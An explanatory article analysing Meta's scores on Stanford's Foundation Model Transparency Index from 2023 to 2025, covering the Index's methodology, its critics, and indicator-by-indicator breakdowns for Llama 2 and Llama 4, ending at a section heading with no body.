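# Meta's scores on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2023 to 2025

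## How the Index scores a developer

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies tell the public about their foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. Researchers led by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) have published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. In each edition, they ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer has disclosed, and the developer earns one point for each yes.

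Meta, which develops the Llama models, scored 54 in the first edition, the highest of ten developers. It scored 60 in the second and 31 in the third. These scores are hard to compare directly because the researchers gathered their evidence differently each time and rewrote most of the questions before the third edition.

The project began as a response to growing secrecy. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, cite OpenAI's GPT-4, released that year. Its technical report (a developer's longer paper on how it built, trained and tested a model) left out the model's size, its hardware and the make-up of its training data. The researchers thought the industry was repeating the history of social media, where companies disclosed little about content moderation or data sharing until the harm was plain. In response, they borrowed the composite index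 from the social sciences. A composite index, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, breaks a vague quality into many small things that researchers can check, then adds up the results.

The team's members come from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and, in 2025, Berkeley. They declare their ties to companies. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Percy Liang is a former Google postdoc and Microsoft consultant who co-founded Together AI. Shayne Longpre worked at Google in 2022 and then on projects linked to BigCode, a joint winner in 2024. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores.

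### What a point stands for

The researchers call each question an indicator and sort the 100 into three domains. Upstream indicators concern what went into the model, such as data, human labor and computing power. Model indicators concern the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks. Downstream indicators concern its use and effects, such as who may use it and how many people do. The first two editions had 32 upstream, 33 model and 35 downstream indicators; the third had 34, 30 and 36.

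The Index awards points only for disclosure. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch article from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives two examples. A company that discloses that it does not pay its workers a living wage still earns the point, as does one that reports heavy energy use. A high score is therefore not evidence that a model is safe. A developer could also test its model thoroughly in private and earn no points for it. Bommasani and colleagues hope that regulators and others will act on the disclosed facts, but they concede that this may not happen and that companies can use a show of openness to deflect harder questions.

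Transparency also differs from open weights. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. When they are open, anyone can download them, though the developer may keep the training data and code to itself. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) calls a model open if its weights are public, and a company transparent if it discloses significant information about its practices. In the 2025 edition of the Index, releasing the weights earned one point directly.

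Developers of open models score higher on average, mostly because they disclose more upstream, but their scores vary widely. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's web page, gives IBM 95 and the Chinese company Alibaba 26, though both had released their flagship models' weights. Writer, which sells AI to businesses and kept its weights closed, scored 72. The distinction between open weights and transparency matters for Meta, whose assessed models had open weights in all three editions.

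### From a flagship model to a score

The team scores each company on one flagship model, since most developers have several. In 2023 the researchers chose the model themselves, based on which seemed most prominent or capable. In 2024 companies chose, with guidance to consider resources spent, capabilities and effect on society. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* the risk that a company might nominate whichever model it had been most open about, and that outsiders would know too little about its operations to object. In 2025 companies chose again, in consultation with the team.

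Two researchers review the evidence on a company and separately score each indicator 0 or 1. To earn a point, the developer must have stated the relevant fact explicitly. For example, a company that trained a model on its own machines must say that it owns them to earn the point for hardware ownership, even if this seems obvious. Otherwise, the scorers tended to be generous in the first two editions. They usually gave the point when a company had only half earned it, and they generally gave it when a company openly said it did not do the thing in question, such as collect user feedback.

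The two scorers agreed on 85.2% of 1,000 decisions in 2023, 85.3% of 1,400 in 2024 and 89.4% of 1,300 in 2025. Where they disagreed, they discussed the case and settled on one score. Two people answering yes or no will often agree by luck, so for 2023 the team also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 55% of the time. The first readings differed on about 15 of a typical company's 100 indicators in 2023 and about 11 in 2025. Scoring these yes-or-no indicators therefore involves a fair amount of judgment, and a gap of a point or two between companies means little.

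Next, the company sees its provisional scores and can respond. In 2023, companies had two weeks to do so and could cite only information that was public on September 15 of that year. Eight of the ten companies, including Meta, contested scores. On average, each challenged 8.75 scores and gained 1.25 points. In the later editions, this step became a long exchange of emails and video calls in which companies could also add to their disclosures. In 2025, companies clarified or updated their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points.

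The final score is the sum of 100 equally weighted indicators, though some are much harder to satisfy than others. In 2025, all 13 companies earned the point for publishing terms of use, but none earned the point for disclosing how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate the model. Equal weighting also means that topics with more indicators count for more. The original list had ten indicators on data and two on trustworthiness.

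### Three ways of gathering the evidence

For the first edition, the team used only public documents. The researchers collected each company's main publications, then ran a structured search for each indicator, using company websites and repeatable Google searches. Typical sources were technical reports and model cards, which are short public documents that give a model's basic properties, intended uses and test results. The team reasoned that if such a thorough search found nothing, the company had not been transparent on that point. The method was slow, and the researchers could still miss public information. Documents often addressed an indicator only indirectly, which left more to the scorers' judgment.

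In 2024 the Index's researchers kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for a point, but asked companies to supply the evidence. They approached 19 developers, and 14 submitted a transparency report that answered the indicators one by one. Companies could include facts they had never published, which became public when the report was published. Unlike the 2023 scores, which reflected only what a company had already disclosed on its own, the 2024 scores also reflected what it was willing to disclose when asked.

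Under self-reporting, companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, which added 14.2 points to the average score. Self-reporting could also lower a company's score, because the team now treated anything the company did not report as undisclosed. In 2023, the researchers had several times found qualifying information in documents that the company itself did not think sufficient.

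The 2025 edition used both methods. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the team contacted 23 developers, and seven agreed to write reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Stanford CRFM reports that participation fell from 74% to 30%. To avoid leaving out important companies, the team wrote reports for six more: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. For these it went back to searching public documents, and an AI agent ran the same search in parallel. For about 13 indicators per company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed, and for about eight it missed material that they had found. People checked everything the agent retrieved.

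The published scores average about 54 for the seven companies that wrote their own reports and 25 for the six that did not. Self-reporting companies have an advantage because only a company can reveal its unpublished facts. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general, so the gap should not be attributed entirely to the method. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on inherently public things, such as released weights or a change log, where writing the report should bring no advantage. The self-reporting companies still scored higher, with 4.6 points against 3.5.

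### The 2025 revision of the indicators

Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were modified, split or merged from old ones, and nine stayed the same. An advisory board and outside AI researchers reviewed the new list.

Some of the changes made points harder to earn. Under the old rules, a developer could earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. The team came to think that readers learned nothing useful from a phrase as broad as "text generation". Under the new indicator, a developer must disclose which capabilities it specifically optimized for during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The standard for reproducible tests is also stricter, and a developer must now publish the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its evaluation.

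Other changes made points easier to get. The old indicator on data sources required a developer to disclose all of them, while the new ones require only the five largest of each kind. A company that trains its models on rented machines and doesn't know how much energy they used can now earn the point for energy use by saying so and naming the provider that has the figure.

The new indicators mostly reflect changes in the industry. Several cover synthetic data, which AI models generate for use in training, and others cover usage data from a company's own products. The team also added indicators about the companies, including how they organize the staff who build the model and whether anyone reviews it before release.

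### Meta's scores and ranks

| Edition | Meta's flagship | Meta's score | Meta's rank | Average score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Llama 2 | 54 | 1st of 10 | 37 | 54 (Meta) |
| May 2024 | Llama 2 70B | 60 | 6th of 14 | 58 | 85 (BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow) |
| December 2025 | Llama 4 | 31 | 9th of 13 | 40.69 | 95 (IBM) |

The team never scored Llama 3. Meta put forward Llama 2 again in 2024, in its 70-billion-parameter version, and by the third edition its flagship was Llama 4. The first two scores are therefore for the same model on the same questions, with different evidence, while the third is for a model two generations later on mostly new questions.

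Meta's score rose six points in 2024, but its rank fell from first to sixth because the average rose by 21 points. The five developers ahead of it were the BigCode partnership, the German startup Aleph Alpha, AI21 Labs, IBM and Microsoft. In 2025 eight companies finished above Meta, the closest being DeepSeek with 32. Meta had the lowest score of the seven companies that wrote their own reports.

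The set of companies scored also changed between editions, so a company's rank depends partly on which others were included. Six companies appear in all three editions: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Among those six, Meta ranked first in 2023, second in 2024 and last in 2025.

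## Llama 2 scored twice: from public documents and from Meta's own report

Llama 2's score rose from 54 in 2023 to 60 in 2024, although the questions and the standard for awarding a point stayed the same. The increase therefore came from differences in the evidence, which Meta supplied the second time, and in how the team interpreted it.

### Where the 54 points came from

Four developers finished well above the 2023 average of 37.

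| Developer and model | Upstream (of 32) | Model (of 33) | Downstream (of 35) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 | 14 | 22 | 18 | 54 |
| Hugging Face, BLOOMZ | 21 | 16 | 16 | 53 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 7 | 20 | 21 | 48 |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 2 | 16 | 13 | 18 | 47 |

Meta led only in the model domain. It came third on upstream disclosures, and both OpenAI and Google scored higher on downstream ones. But its rivals' scores were more uneven. OpenAI had half of Meta's upstream points, and Stability AI scored nine points below Meta in the model domain.

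Meta's six-point overall lead over OpenAI came from basic facts about the model and its training. Meta earned all six points for model basics, which include size and architecture, and four of the seven for computing power. It also earned all three points for access to the model, one of which required open weights. Across these three categories, Meta scored seven points more than OpenAI. Much of the information was in the technical report that Meta had published with Llama 2.

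Stability AI disclosed as much as Meta about computing power, but scored only one point to Meta's seven on risks and the measures taken to reduce them. That difference accounts for almost the whole gap between the two companies' scores.

Meta placed first, one point ahead of Hugging Face, which was scored on BLOOMZ, an open model built by BigScience, a research collaboration that Hugging Face led. The two companies' scores differed on 27 indicators. Meta earned 14 points that Hugging Face missed, including all seven for risks and mitigations and four for computing power and energy use. Hugging Face earned 13 that Meta missed, eight of them for data sources, data labor and access to the training data.

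Bommasani and colleagues also group the indicators into smaller subdomains. The table shows the share of points Meta earned in each of the 13 largest, with the 2024 results for comparison.

| Subdomain | Average, 2023 | Meta, 2023 | Meta, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Data labor | 17% | 29% | 29% |
| Computing power | 17% | 57% | 71% |
| Methods | 48% | 75% | 75% |
| Model basics | 63% | 100% | 100% |
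| Model access | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| Capabilities | 62% | 60% | 100% |
| Risks | 24% | 57% | 71% |
| Model mitigations | 26% | 60% | 60% |
| Distribution | 59% | 71% | 71% |
| Usage policy | 44% | 40% | 40% |
| Feedback | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Impact | 11% | 14% | 14% |

Some of these results are weak evidence of Meta's openness. In 2023 Meta was the only one of the ten developers to miss the point for describing its model's capabilities, although it earned the points for demonstrating and testing them. The researchers were generous in giving Meta its single point for impact. They based it on Hugging Face's list of the applications it hosts that use Llama 2, which they concede is a poor measure of how many applications depend on a model. They also judged Meta's terms of service by those of Microsoft Azure, Meta's preferred partner for distributing Llama 2.

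### What Meta disclosed about its training data

The 2023 Index had 21 indicators on training data, the people who worked on it, outside access to it, and steps to protect privacy and copyright. Meta earned points on seven of them.

In its technical report, Meta described the training data as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" that excluded data from its own products and services. It earned the point for data size by reporting two trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. It missed the point for data sources because "publicly available" could cover almost anything on the open internet. It also missed the point for explaining how it chose its sources. BLOOMZ was the only model to earn either of those two points.

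Meta earned points for describing how it curated and augmented Llama 2's training data, and for disclosing whether it filtered out harmful material. It wrote that it had left the data largely unfiltered so that the model would be useful for tasks such as detecting hate speech. Under the Index's rules, a developer can earn the filtering point with an answer like this as well as by describing a filter.

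Meta wrote that it had removed data from certain sites known to contain a lot of personal information about private individuals. This earned it the point for privacy mitigations, but not the one for disclosing whether the data contained personal information, because removing some sites doesn't show what was left in the rest.

Neither Meta nor any other developer earned points for identifying the data's creators, copyright status or licenses. Meta did earn a point for the license on the model itself. Bommasani and colleagues note that copyright and licensing were already the subject of lawsuits, and that companies may see legal risk in disclosure. Meta also earned no point for measures to reduce copyright problems, and neither of the two points for letting outsiders search or download the data.

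On data labor, Meta disclosed that it used human workers and published instructions it gave them. It earned no points on the indicators covering who employed them, where they lived, what they were paid, what protections they had or which outside firms were involved.

Meta disclosed the size of Llama 2's training data and some of how it processed that data, but very little about where the data came from. An author could not tell from these disclosures whether Llama 2 had been trained on a particular book. Even so, Meta scored four out of ten in the data subdomain, twice the average, and only BLOOMZ scored higher, with six.

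### Reaction to Meta's first place

The Index's creators did not present the result as a success for Meta. Stanford CRFM (2023) wrote in its summary that no major developer was close to adequate transparency. In The Decoder's news article on the launch, *Foundation Model Transparency Index shows lack of transparency among AI companies*, lead author Rishi Bommasani warned against treating Meta as the goalpost. Wan and colleagues later cited coverage by journalists Kevin Roose and Karen Hao as a sign of the first edition's reach.

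Meta contested some of its provisional scores, but most of its reaction is not public because the team had promised companies to keep their correspondence about scores private.

The most detailed criticism came from four people with a stake in BLOOMZ, the runner-up, because they had worked on it or belonged to institutions that had. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert and three co-authors (2023) argued that the Index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They thought it absurd to mark down a project designed around openness for a lack of transparency. EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models, also published the critique, and its version contains later corrections.

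They also argue that many indicators make sense only for a company running a paid service. Such a company can explain how users may appeal a ban or which industries its customers work in, but a research group that releases a model for anyone to download usually can't. The objection is fair when comparing open models with closed ones, but it does little to explain why Llama 2 beat BLOOMZ, because Meta had released Llama 2's weights too. Neither model earned a point for usage policy enforcement, appeals or monitoring of use.

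The critics' more damaging objection for Meta is that writing about what a model might do wrong is good practice but isn't transparency. They compare it to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries. Without the 12 indicators on risks and mitigations, BLOOMZ would have beaten Llama 2 by 53 points to 47. I would not drop all 12, since some cover published test results, which are surely a form of transparency. But BLOOMZ would still win, 53 to 50, if only the indicators for describing and demonstrating risks and mitigations were dropped.

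The critics also allege plain errors. The researchers gave BLOOMZ no point for naming the owner of its hardware, although the critics point out that the BLOOMZ paper names it. That point would have tied BLOOMZ with Llama 2, which led by one. The critics' full rescoring gave BLOOMZ 87, later revised to 85, but they rescored only their own model, and a fair comparison would score Llama 2 just as generously.

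Both sides made mistakes. Lambert wrote that BLOOMZ had lost points for not disclosing its data workers' wages and locations, but the published scores show that it earned both points. EleutherAI's revised version drops the passage. Bommasani and colleagues write that no company earned the point for copyright mitigations, but their table gives BLOOMZ that point.

The critics also complain that the Index counts some topics more than once. For example, one indicator covers whether a developer tested for unintentional harm, and another covers whether outsiders could reproduce the test. Merging each of the three overlapping groups they list into a single indicator doesn't change the order, because both models lose two points and Meta stays one point ahead.

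The Index team replied to some of these criticisms in correspondence that EleutherAI quotes. The team said that six indicators reward the release of weights, including those for a change log and a policy on retiring old versions. The critics answered that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of the six, and the published scores confirm this. On user data, the team said that a developer could earn points by stating that it does not store or sell any. The critics thought it unreasonable to expect researchers to disclaim in advance everything that someone might later ask about.

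According to the 2023 paper, BLOOMZ missed several points for data because its developers had documented the creators, licenses and personal information in the data for BLOOM, the model it was based on, but not in the data they added afterward. That reading of the rules is defensible, but Meta's lead over BLOOMZ is still too small to show that Meta was the more transparent developer, particularly on data, where BLOOMZ was clearly ahead. Meta's lead over the closed models is more robust, and the weighting the critics preferred would have widened it.

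### Meta's report and the 60 points of 2024

Self-reporting dealt with one of the critics' complaints, since developers could now point to facts that a search might miss. Meta submitted its report in February 2024 and approved the final version before publication. The developers' reports also include disclosures that the team found useful but not sufficient to earn a point.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) gives the changes by subdomain. Meta gained two points for capabilities, one for computing power and one for risks. The other two points came from the smaller subdomains not shown in the table above.

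Meta now had full marks for capabilities because it gained the only two points it had missed in 2023, one for describing the model's capabilities and one for evaluation by third parties. Neither gain seems to reflect much new disclosure. Meta had already published demonstrations and tests of several capabilities, so a description required little new information, and outsiders had more time to test the model.

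Meta probably gained the point for computing power by disclosing more detail. In 2023 it had missed the indicators for total computation, hardware and wider environmental impact, and in 2024 several companies released new information on the first two. If Meta kept the four risk points it already had, the new one must be for either deliberate misuse or outside evaluation. The remaining two points most likely came from the subdomain on policy for how the model should behave, where Meta had earned none of the three points in 2023 and the average score rose from 23% to 69%.

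Meta, like the other 13 developers, disclosed new information in its report. Its score rose by six points, compared with an average of 19 for the eight developers scored in both editions.

Like Meta, AI21 Labs nominated the same model as before, and its own report raised Jurassic-2's score from 25 to 75. The company published its first model card and disclosed that building the model had emitted 200 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. Meta had less to gain from a report because it had already published so much when it released Llama 2. That openness had put it 17 points above the average in 2023, but its lead shrank to two points once other companies answered the same questions.

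New entrants also pushed Meta down the ranking. Three of the five developers that finished above it, Aleph Alpha, IBM and Microsoft, had not been in the first edition. The trade publication CIO Dive highlighted IBM's lead over Meta and other large technology companies. Hugging Face returned with different partners and a different model, StarCoder, and took first place with all 32 upstream points.

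Meta's upstream scores barely changed. Its data and data labor scores were the same as in 2023, while the average rose from 20% to 34% for data and from 17% to 50% for data labor. Part of the rise in data labor came from companies stating that they used no outside workers, but without those companies the average was still 36%, compared with Meta's 29%. Only StarCoder's developers earned points for data creators, copyright status, licenses and personal information.

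These unchanged scores are stronger evidence than the original ones. In 2023, a missing point could mean that the researchers had overlooked a document. In 2024, they asked Meta directly, and it still did not give answers that met the standard. Some developers told the team that they withheld information about data because of legal risk, and others said they did not have the information requested. The team does not say whether Meta gave either explanation.

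## Llama 4 in 2025: which points Meta earned and missed

For the third edition, Meta again wrote its own report, this time on Llama 4, which it had released in April 2025. Llama 4 consists of two models, Scout and Maverick. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Scout has 109 billion parameters (weights) and Maverick has 400 billion, but each uses only 17 billion per token.

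Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives Meta's answer, the score and the scorers' reason for each indicator. Meta earned 31 of the 100 points, with 7 of 34 upstream points, 12 of 30 model points and 12 of 36 downstream points.

| Subdomain | Points | What earned them |
|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | **7 of 34** | |
| Data acquisition | 4 of 12 | Acquisition methods, web crawler, use of product data, notice to users |
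| Data processing | 0 of 3 | |
| Data properties | 1 of 5 | Data size |
| Computing power | 2 of 9 | Owner of the hardware, carbon emissions |
| Methods | 0 of 3 | |
| Other resources | 0 of 2 | |
| **Model** | **12 of 30** | |
| Model information | 3 of 4 | Basic properties, architecture, parent model |
| Model access | 2 of 4 | Open weights, policy on research credits |
| Capabilities | 2 of 4 | List of capabilities, test results |
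| Risks | 1 of 5 | List of risks |
| Model mitigations | 0 of 5 | |
| Release | 4 of 8 | Risk thresholds, change log, numerical precision, terms of use |
| **Downstream** | **12 of 36** | |
| Usage data | 0 of 5 | |
| Impact | 1 of 7 | Assessment of benefits |
| Post-deployment monitoring | 2 of 7 | Bug bounty, process for reporting flaws |
| Model behavior policy | 3 of 4 | Response style, system prompt, intermediate tokens |
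| Downstream mitigations | 4 of 5 | Safeguards for developers and for enterprises, detection of AI output, responsible-use guide |
| Acceptable use policy | 2 of 5 | Who may use the model, what they may use it for |
| Accountability | 0 of 3 | |

Meta gave no information on 51 of the 100 indicators. It answered the other 49 and earned 30 points for them, and the scorers awarded one more point on an indicator it had left blank, for a total of 31. Of the 69 points Meta missed, 50 were on indicators it left blank and 19 were on answers the scorers found inadequate.

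Meta could also have earned the point on at least 18 of the 69 indicators it missed by stating that it did not do the thing in question or lacked the information. One such indicator covers protecting the weights against theft. Meta gives Llama 4's weights away, so it might have earned that point by saying it took no such measures.

The 2025 paper gives Meta 31 points and Anthropic 46, except in a passage on members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, where they have 28 and 43. With the higher figures, the 13 companies' scores total 529, which gives the published average of 40.69. Changing only Meta's score to 28 would lower the average to 40.46. Meta's indicators also add up to 31, so the 28 is probably left over from an earlier round of scoring.

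### Training data

Twenty indicators cover where the training data came from, how Meta processed it and what it contained. Meta earned points on five of them, left 14 blank and gave an inadequate answer on one.

Meta disclosed that for Llama 4 it used publicly available data, licensed data and information from its own products, including public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. For Llama 2, it had said it used no data from its products. Meta earned points for disclosing its acquisition methods and for naming the products.

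The point for acquisition methods was generous. The indicator also covers new human-written data and synthetic data, and Meta used both but mentioned neither in its answer. In Llama 4's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces, Meta wrote that it had combined human-generated data from vendors with synthetic data when fine-tuning the model for safety. Meta quoted this passage elsewhere in its report, in an answer about the model's tone. It left blank all five indicators on who produced such data, what instructions the workers received, how they were treated and what the synthetic data was for.

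Meta earned the web crawler point by naming its crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, and explaining how to block it with robots.txt, the file where a website lists which crawlers may visit. It also disclosed that two of its other crawlers may ignore that file, one when a user requests a page and the other during security checks. This is one of the report's more useful disclosures because website owners can act on it.

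Meta earned the point for notifying users with a page in its Privacy Center, which explains that Meta trains on public posts and comments but not on those shared with a smaller audience. Meta's answer doesn't cover how people learn that it also trains on their conversations with Meta AI.

The data size indicator requires a breakdown by type of data, such as text and images, but Meta reported only a total for each model, about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick. The scorers awarded the point anyway, noting just "22 trillion tokens", though on a strict reading Meta should not have received it.

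Meta didn't earn the point for public datasets because it didn't name any. It gave no information about the companies it licensed data from or what it paid them. It also didn't disclose which languages and subjects its training data covered, whether any outsider had access to it, or where others could obtain the same data.

Some of this information was already public. In its launch announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta wrote that it had trained on 200 languages, more than 100 of them with over a billion tokens each. It also said that it had used older Llama models to judge the difficulty of its fine-tuning examples and had discarded more than half of them as too easy. Neither statement would have earned a point, because the indicators require the share of each main language and a full list of processing methods. But they show that Meta was willing to discuss its data when the details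 made a good technical story.

Facebook users can learn from Meta's answers that the company trains on public posts, but as with Llama 2, authors and publishers can't tell whether it used a particular book.

### Computing power, energy and carbon

Meta reported using 7.38 million GPU-hours to train the two models. A GPU-hour is one processor running for one hour, and Meta used Nvidia H100s, each with a maximum power of 700 watts. Meta relied on this information in its answers to five indicators and earned no points on any.

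Energy was the nearest miss. The scorers rejected the answer because watts measure power, the rate of energy use, and not the total. But Meta had supplied everything needed to work out the total for the chips:

7,380,000 GPU-hours × 700 watts = 5,166,000,000 watt-hours, or 5,166 megawatt-hours

This is an estimate, and the chips may have run below their maximum power. The calculation also seems to leave out the energy used by cooling and other equipment. Meta wrote that it adjusted its power figure for the data center's efficiency, but the figure, 700 watts, is the chip's rating.

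Meta had probably done this calculation itself, because its reported emissions are about what one would get by multiplying the chips' energy use by a typical figure for the American grid. It reported 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, based on the electricity grids where it trained the models. Dividing that by 5,166 megawatt-hours gives 0.387 tons per megawatt-hour, close to the 0.375 that the Index team uses for American data centers in its sample answer.

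The scorers gave Meta the point for emissions, even though under the indicator the emissions should correspond to the energy figure, which Meta had not given. Meta also reported "market-based" emissions of zero, on the grounds that it matches all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy.

Training compute, the total number of calculations, is harder to recover. The scorers wanted it in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common approximation is:

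training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The factor of 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

| Model | Calculation | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| Scout | 6 × 17 billion × 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| Maverick | 6 × 17 billion × 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
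| Both | | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |

The GPU-hours allow a rough check of this estimate. Meta reported reaching 390 trillion operations per second on each chip while training Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model. At that speed, the 7.38 million GPU-hours for Scout and Maverick would be about 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, or 1.6 times the estimate. A reader can therefore work out the order of magnitude but not a reliable figure. Both estimates also leave out the later stages of training, which the indicator includes. The scorers had better grounds for withholding this point than the one for energy.

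Meta trained the smaller models partly by distillation, which means they learned to imitate Behemoth's outputs. Meta's table of GPU-hours and emissions has no row for Behemoth. The model has 288 billion active parameters, and Meta described a training mixture of more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was trained on 30 trillion, the same formula gives about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, eight times the total for Scout and Maverick. Most of the computing behind Llama 4 may therefore be missing from Meta's disclosed figures.

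Meta also missed the points for the number of chips and the length of training. A reader can't work out either figure from the total of 7.38 million GPU-hours, which could mean 10,000 chips running for 31 days or 20,000 running for 15. Meta earned a point for saying that it trained the models on its own clusters, but it gave no information on water use, the cost of the model, how it divided computing power among its teams or how it organized the staff.

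Meta also left blank the two indicators on the stages of training and the purpose of each stage, although its launch announcement covers both. Meta wrote that it followed the main training run with a "mid-training" stage, which improved core abilities and taught the model to handle longer inputs. It then did a light round of training on example answers, a longer round of reinforcement learning on difficult prompts, and a final round that used preferences between answers to correct remaining problems. Meta cited the same announcement for four other indicators, and citing it here might well have earned one or two more points.

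### What the open weights were worth

Meta earned a point for releasing Llama 4's weights, and the release helped it earn several others. The scorers gave it the point for research credits, because anyone can download the model and run it. Some companies offer these credits so that outsiders can study a model without paying. Meta also got the point for intermediate tokens, the text a model produces before its final answer. It argued that whoever runs the model can see everything it produces, but the indicator is about end users, who often reach a model through someone else's app.

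Two more points depended partly on the public files. Meta disclosed the numerical precision of its released weights, and the scorers assumed that this applied to most services offering the model, although Meta had not named any. For the change log, Meta pointed to a set of code repositories. The indicator calls for a record of what changed in each version, but the scorers accepted the repositories because together they could help users trace changes.

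Meta deserved the point for architecture but cited the wrong evidence. It linked to an old code repository whose front page had been directing visitors elsewhere since Llama 3.1. Llama 4 was Meta's first mixture-of-experts model, so the old code would not be enough to build it. The newer repository does contain the architecture, according to the OSAI Index, a separate project that rates the openness of AI models. The OSAI Index found code for running Llama 4 but none for training it, which is why Meta missed the Transparency Index's point for code access.

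Meta received no point on the indicator for how much time and computing power the model needs to perform a specified task. Meta answered that any developer could measure this using the weights, but that answer did not disclose the figures, and most people don't have the hardware to run the test.

The OSAI Index notes that a person must accept Meta's license and provide a large amount of personal information to inspect Llama 4's weights. The license excludes individuals and companies based in the European Union, though people there may use products that contain the models. A company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for permission. The Transparency Index's scorers judged that the download form did not substantially restrict access, and their rules allow geographic limits as long as the developer states them. By stating these restrictions, Meta earned another point for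 disclosing who may use the model.

### Risks and mitigations

Meta earned one of the five points for risks, for naming the ones it had focused on: chemical, biological and other weapons, child safety, and cyberattacks. It described tests for all three but published almost no results. For cyberattacks, it concluded that Llama 4 did not plausibly enable catastrophic outcomes, but gave no scores to support this. One indicator requires measurements for most of the listed risks, so denying Meta that point seems fair.

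In its launch announcement, Meta published figures on political bias, reporting that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. It gave no comparable numbers for weapons or child safety.

Meta also did not disclose whether any outside organization had tested the model before release. The model card mentions experts in cybersecurity and other fields without naming them. Meta did earn a point, under release, for publishing the thresholds at which it would consider a model too risky to release.

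Meta earned none of the five points for mitigations, meaning steps taken during post-training to make the model safer. Meta first wrote that it applied "a range of techniques", which the scorers found too vague. It then added a description of Llama Guard 4, a separate model that screens prompts and responses for 14 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. The scorers replied that a filter around the model is not a change to the model itself. The distinction is reasonable, especially for open weights, because anyone who downloads Llama 4 can run it without the filter.

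Meta could probably have scored higher with little effort. The team's sample answer for the first mitigation indicator is two sentences long, naming two training methods and stating that the developer uses no others. Meta had already described its safety fine-tuning in the model card. The indicators on how well the mitigations work are harder to meet because they require test results from before and after the mitigations are applied.

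### Usage and impact

Twelve indicators cover who uses the model, how much they use it and what effect it has. Meta earned the point for one. It linked to a page of customer stories, where the scorers found a claim that the coding company CodeGPT had used Maverick to save developers more than 30% of their time. Any quantitative assessment of benefits earns this point, including a customer's success story on the model developer's own website.

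When asked which of its products used Llama 4, Meta answered "Meta's Family of Apps", but the scorers wanted names. Meta had given them in the launch announcement, where it invited people to try the model in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram Direct, and on the web. Meta also reported that Meta AI had a billion monthly users but didn't break that number down by app.

Meta gave no figures on the number of queries, the countries where people use the model, or the split between consumers and businesses. It can't observe much of what happens on other people's computers. The rules allow for this, since a developer can earn two of the points by saying it has no data on outside products or business customers, but Meta did not say so. That limitation also would not explain why Meta gave no such figures for its own apps.

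Meta discloses that it trains on public posts and chatbot conversations, but the answer on whether a person can later have them removed from the training data is also blank. This may be the report's most important omission for users of Meta's apps.

### Where the scoring was lenient or strict

Three downstream points that Meta earned are hard to defend under the published rules. Meta cited tools that detect AI-generated audio as a way to detect content generated by Llama 4, but Llama 4 produces only text and code. Meta gave no answer about safeguards for enterprise customers, and the scorers awarded the point because it had mentioned Llama Guard elsewhere. For the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, Meta supplied a template for developers to adapt, but the indicator requires the full prompt in use on at least one service. The scorers wrote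 that confirmation from Meta would be helpful.

The scorers were less generous about Meta's internal review. Meta left blank the indicator on whether any group reviews a model before release, but its answer on risk evaluation described a team of reviewers and a leadership group that can approve a model or demand more tests. If a mention of Llama Guard elsewhere in the report could earn the enterprise point, this description could arguably have earned the oversight point.

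A strict scorer might remove those three downstream points and the ones for data size, the change log and numerical precision, leaving Meta with 25. A scorer who kept all six and also credited the energy total, the two indicators on training stages and the internal review would give it 35. If the other companies' scores stayed the same, 25 would put Meta just below Alibaba and 35 would put it level with OpenAI, but those scores might change too, since the team may have been equally lenient or strict with the other companies.

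## Why Meta's score fell: less disclosure or a harder test

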